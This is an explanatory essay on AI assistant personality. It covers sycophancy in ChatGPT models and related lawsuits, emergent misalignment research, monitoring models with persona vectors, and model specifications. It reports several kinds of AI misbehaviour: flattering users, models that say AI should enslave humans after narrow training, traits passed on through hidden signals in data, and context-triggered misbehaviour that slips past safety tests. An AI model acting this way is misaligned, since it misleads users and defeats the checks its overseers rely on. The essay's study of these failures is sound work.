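OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and claims that GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies by more than two thirds, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but there is some outside confirmation. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol did less to encourage delusional thinking or dependence.

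The problem hasn't disappeared. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that OpenAI updated ChatGPT again on 29 October 2026 to shorten its answers and remove excessive flattery. The change applies to the free version and the Go plan. Plus and Pro subscribers keep the same main model, but they can ask for a plainer tone in their custom instructions, which work as a persona prompt.

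Flattery is hard to measure. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and more connected, and ChatGPT only partly agreed. In a new conversation, the journalist said it had made people lonelier, and ChatGPT replied "Broadly, yes."

The journalist thought the model's position had shifted slightly towards the user's. But a model with a fixed view that social media does more harm than good could give both answers. A better test would also ask the question without stating an opinion, and measure how far each stated opinion moves the answer. It would need many questions, whereas this was one of five informal trials.

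### What does an agreeable manner do to users?

The best evidence on flattery by assistants comes from a study of 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. Tom's Guide reports that when people described personal dilemmas, the models took their side 49% more often than humans did. If humans sided with the person in 40 cases out of 100, the models would do so in about 60. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering replies and became more convinced that they were right.

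This makes users' ratings a poor safeguard, since people give high ratings to replies that mislead them. But the study is about flattery, which is narrower than any of the Big Five traits. An assistant can be kind and patient without telling users they are right. To isolate the effect of agreeableness, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the advice the same, then measure how much people trust the assistant and how often they return.

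People also seem to become attached to a particular personality. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users complained that the new model was dull and robotic, and the company brought GPT-4o back for a time. Frising and Balcells cite this as an example of how much an assistant's personality matters to its users. People said they missed the old model's personality, but the two models differed in other ways too, so the complaints don't isolate the effect of personality.

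According to Tom's Hardware, the Wall Street Journal linked long conversations with GPT-4o to seven suicides, a murder-suicide, and a mass shooting. These links don't establish that the model caused any of the deaths. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, and with hundreds of millions of users, some tragedies would follow long conversations even if the chatbot had no effect.

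In October 2026, at least eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also claim that OpenAI designed it to be agreeable so that users would trust it (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026), though no court has established any of these allegations.

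OpenAI's spokesman, Eric Porterfield, replied that the company has built protections for young users that many competitors lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) also reports the company's claim that half of the teenagers who use ChatGPT for conversation take a break when reminded. These safeguards are separate from the assistant's personality, and the reply doesn't address the claim that the personality itself encourages too much trust.

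Enrique Cortés-Rello, an AI specialist interviewed for Expansión's *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír?* (2026), sees no evidence that companies designed their models to keep people hooked. He thinks models learned to please from human writing, because people like to please one another. OpenAI describes a second cause, which is that it then trained GPT-4o on users' approval. Models could learn to please in either way without anyone intending to manipulate users.

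### How can narrow training change a whole character?

Training a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned more broadly, although developers usually expect such training to have a narrow effect. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, having first described it in a preprint in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

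It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It declared that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and offered illegal advice. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were harmful, compared with none of the original model's. For GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

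Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. The effect apparently depended on the intention that the reply implied.

Another of their experiments is closer to personality training. They used a persona prompt to tell a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the prompt and trained GPT-4o on the numbers alone, many of which had bad associations, such as 666. The trained model also gave misaligned answers, even without the persona prompt, especially when the questions had the same format as the training data.

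Removing the suspicious numbers isn't enough to prevent this. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* tested number sequences from a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code. The researchers removed every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, but training on the rest could still cause misalignment. A developer who takes persona data from another model therefore can't rely on reading the data to find out which traits it will pass on.

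### Why would insecure code make a model evil?

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarises one explanation, the persona selection model. In this account, a language model learns about many kinds of character from its original training text, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. A reply with a hidden security flaw suggests a malicious or sarcastic character, so training on such replies strengthens that character in all contexts.

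This resembles updating a belief on new evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(reply | malicious) / P(reply | helpful).

Suppose the odds of a malicious character start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious character is three times as likely as a helpful one to hide a flaw. Ten replies with hidden flaws multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, raising them to about 59 to 1. If the user has asked for flawed code, a helpful character is as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the odds don't change. A real model doesn't carry out this calculation, but the example fits the result of the control experiment. The theory doesn't predict how consistent the new character will be.

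*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that broad misalignment depends on a few directions in a model's activations that are present before any harmful training. Removing those directions throughout training reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not undergone the harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

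Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the source of the bad character. These programs split a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Harmful training strengthened features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and requests to ignore safety rules. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening just one of these features produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training.

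They then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features and found descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking political posts. People wrote most of the web text that models learn from, so the bad character may also come partly from people.

### Does human writing carry the same risk?

Vetter and colleagues also trained models on the pages they had found. They used GPT-4o-mini to tidy up the human-written text without changing its content or tone. For comparison, they also had it write a new question and answer inspired by each page. The table shows results for 1,000 examples at the same training strength, together with the models trained on harmful medical advice.

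| Training text | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned / incoherent | Gemma 3 27B, misaligned / incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages, tidied | 2.3% / 73.3% | 4.6% / 32.1% |
| Model-written answers inspired by those pages | 6.3% / 16.3% | 10.4% / 9.6% |
| Model-written harmful medical advice | 27.5% / 7.1% | 35.0% / 5.4% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that training on the human-written pages doesn't reliably cause emergent misalignment. This would be an advantage for human data, but the table gives the conclusion only limited support. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent, and Gemma 2 gave few coherent answers after training on human text, so incoherence may have hidden some of the misalignment. Among the coherent answers, 8.6% were misaligned, compared with 7.5% after training on the model-written answers. For Gemma 3, the figures are 6.7% after training on human text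 and 11.5% after training on model-written answers.

Format is another possible explanation, since the model-written examples are replies to a user and web pages aren't. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of format from that of a model's phrasing. Betley and colleagues mention another team's experiment in which wrong answers written by people did cause broad misalignment, but again with a lot of incoherent text.

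BIG5-CHAT's format is riskier because a model wrote the replies as parts of a conversation. A developer who uses the disagreeable half to build a rude game character, for example, should test how the model behaves outside the game.

Training on ordinary traits can have unexpected effects too. On HumanEval, a programming test, Llama 3 8B scored 60.4% without a persona and 63.4% when Li and colleagues prompted it to be introverted. After DPO on BIG5-CHAT, the introverted version scored 0.0%. It could probably still program, because it scored 51.4% on a second programming test, close to the original 54.6%. Training had probably changed the form of its answers so that HumanEval's scoring no longer worked on them. That would still be a serious fault in a working product, and no personality questionnaire would reveal it.

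Vetter and colleagues cite work in which a few narrow examples in a prompt also made a model broadly misaligned. But that effect should end when the developer removes the examples.

### Can developers see a change of character coming?

Developers can use persona vectors to monitor a model as well as to steer it, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. They measure how far training has moved the model's average activation along the direction *v* for a trait:

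shift = (h_after − h_before) · v / |v|.

For example, the vector (2, −1) has a length of 2.24. If training moves the average activation from (1, 2) to (2, 2), the change is (1, 0) and the shift is 2 / 2.24 = 0.89, towards the trait. If training instead moves it from (1, 2) to (2, 4), the change is larger but the shift is 0, because the movement is at right angles to the vector.

According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the inventors of persona vectors found that this shift correlated strongly with how much of the trait a trained model showed. They also proposed checking data before training. A developer would run the example replies through the model, measure the activations along the vector for a trait such as "evil", and inspect any dataset that scored high. This could catch problems that a reader would miss. In their experiments, training on mathematics problems with wrong solutions made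 models more inclined to evil, though nothing in the data looked malicious.

The same approach should work for the Big Five. Frising and Balcells found that their vectors cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, but were poor at steering free writing. That weakness matters less for a monitor, which only has to detect a trait. But they didn't test whether the vectors could detect a gradual change in an assistant's manner, which is harder than recognising an adjective in a prompt.

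A monitor also has to track the right features. Vetter and colleagues found that the features that changed most during harmful training weren't the ones most able to cause misalignment. Of the 126 features they chose because their meanings seemed suspicious, only about a fifth could cause misalignment when strengthened. Choosing by meaning still helped a great deal, since features picked at random had almost no effect.

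Adjusting some of these features could also repair a misaligned model. Strengthening a feature linked to claims of being an assistant cut a Llama model's misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. Models trained on harmful security advice were harder to repair.

Ordinary safety tests can miss misbehavior that appears only in certain contexts. *Knowingly Wrong* describes research by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in harmless data, or training on harmless data afterwards, made such models look safe on general questions. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their original training data. Developers therefore need to include such prompts in their tests, and an outside auditor who hasn't seen the training data wouldn't know which ones to try.

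### Stereotypes and invented dangers

A model that learns a trait from people's writing may exaggerate the trait or associate it with unrelated things. Li and colleagues give examples from BIG5-CHAT. In one, after a delivery goes slightly wrong, the highly neurotic character calls it a disaster and accuses the courier of throwing the package around "like trash", while the calm one thanks him and checks the contents. In another, a disagreeable character on a trip to the zoo is offered snacks and asks what the other person really wants.

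Li and colleagues call such replies hallucinations because the characters invent dangers and bad motives that nothing in the scene supports. The word is a little strong for a character who is only being dramatic, but in an assistant, tone can lead to false claims. If someone asks a neurotic assistant about a mild headache, its anxious tone could easily turn into a false warning. Li and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

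In the dataset's word counts, extraverted characters mention friends almost four times as often as introverted ones, and highly agreeable characters use words about social ties more than three times as often as disagreeable ones. Li and colleagues treat such differences as evidence of realism because they go in the same direction as in people. But stereotyped characters would also differ in that direction, since a stereotype usually exaggerates a real difference. A proper check would compare the size of each gap with the gap between real people. At least one gap is also the reverse of the one found in people. Highly agreeable characters use "we" words almost six times as often as disagreeable ones, but in the research Li and colleagues cite, agreeable people use such words less.

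Persona prompts can be just as biased. Li and colleagues tested a list of adjectives that describes introverts as "unfriendly" and "gloomy", people low in openness as "unintelligent", and disagreeable people as "immoral" and "dishonest". None of these follows from a low score on the trait. Vetter and colleagues also cite research showing that persona prompts can change a model's social biases, and that prompts naming a demographic group can make it refuse harmless requests more often for some groups than for others.

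A prompt is easier to correct than a trained model, because a developer can delete "unfriendly" and try again. In a trained model, an unwanted association may come from thousands of replies, and some associations are more likely because the data comes from a young, online population. The developer would have to find the replies, rewrite them and repeat the training.

According to Li and colleagues, replies that are calm, agreeable and moderately extraverted stay closest to the facts. But an agreeable assistant may avoid telling users that they are wrong, even if it also avoids inventing bad motives.

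### Who can see and change the personality?

A prompt is easy to change, so a harmful edit is easy to make and easy to undo. Frising and Balcells mention a case in which an edit to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to praise Hitler. A single edit can therefore do as much damage as a bad training run. But the developer can compare the old prompt with the new one to find the harmful edit, then restore the old prompt. After a faulty training run, the developer can restore an earlier model, as OpenAI did, but finding which part of the training caused the fault is much harder.

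Users usually can't see the prompt or the training data, so they depend on documents companies publish, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models. These describe what a company intends, which may differ from what its assistant does. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company admits that its current models don't fully live up to the document.

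It also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI argues that the right style depends on a person's language, culture and preferences, and that users' comments and context are the best evidence of those preferences. The argument is reasonable, but relying on users' feedback is risky because it can favour flattery, as the GPT-4o case showed. To try to limit this risk, the new version allows a model to adopt a particular viewpoint if the user asks for it, but not to guess one from what the user seems to want to hear.

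Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT that they are a committed Democrat. If they ask about a Supreme Court decision, they should still get both sides of the argument unless they request a partisan view. The distinction between adapting tone and adapting content is sensible, but the warmth studies suggest that a change of tone can affect the content too.

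In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI removed too much. Earlier versions had whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he argues are matters of character rather than style. He prefers Anthropic's constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue over rules. Rules are easier for an outsider to check, but they can't cover every conversation, and a model's general character will probably matter most in situations nobody foresaw.

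The law mostly deals with the effects of a personality. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A friendly manner alone would hardly qualify, and proving that an assistant's flattery caused a particular harm would be difficult. China's separate rules for human-like AI services have been in force since July 2026.

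In the United States, the state lawsuits rely on ordinary consumer law. Arizona accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. If the courts accept that argument, a company could be liable for failing to tell users about a personality it had trained into its assistant, as well as for any harm the personality caused. OpenAI could point out that it publicly explained the GPT-4o failure within days, and the state would still have to show what the company knew about its later models and didn't disclose.
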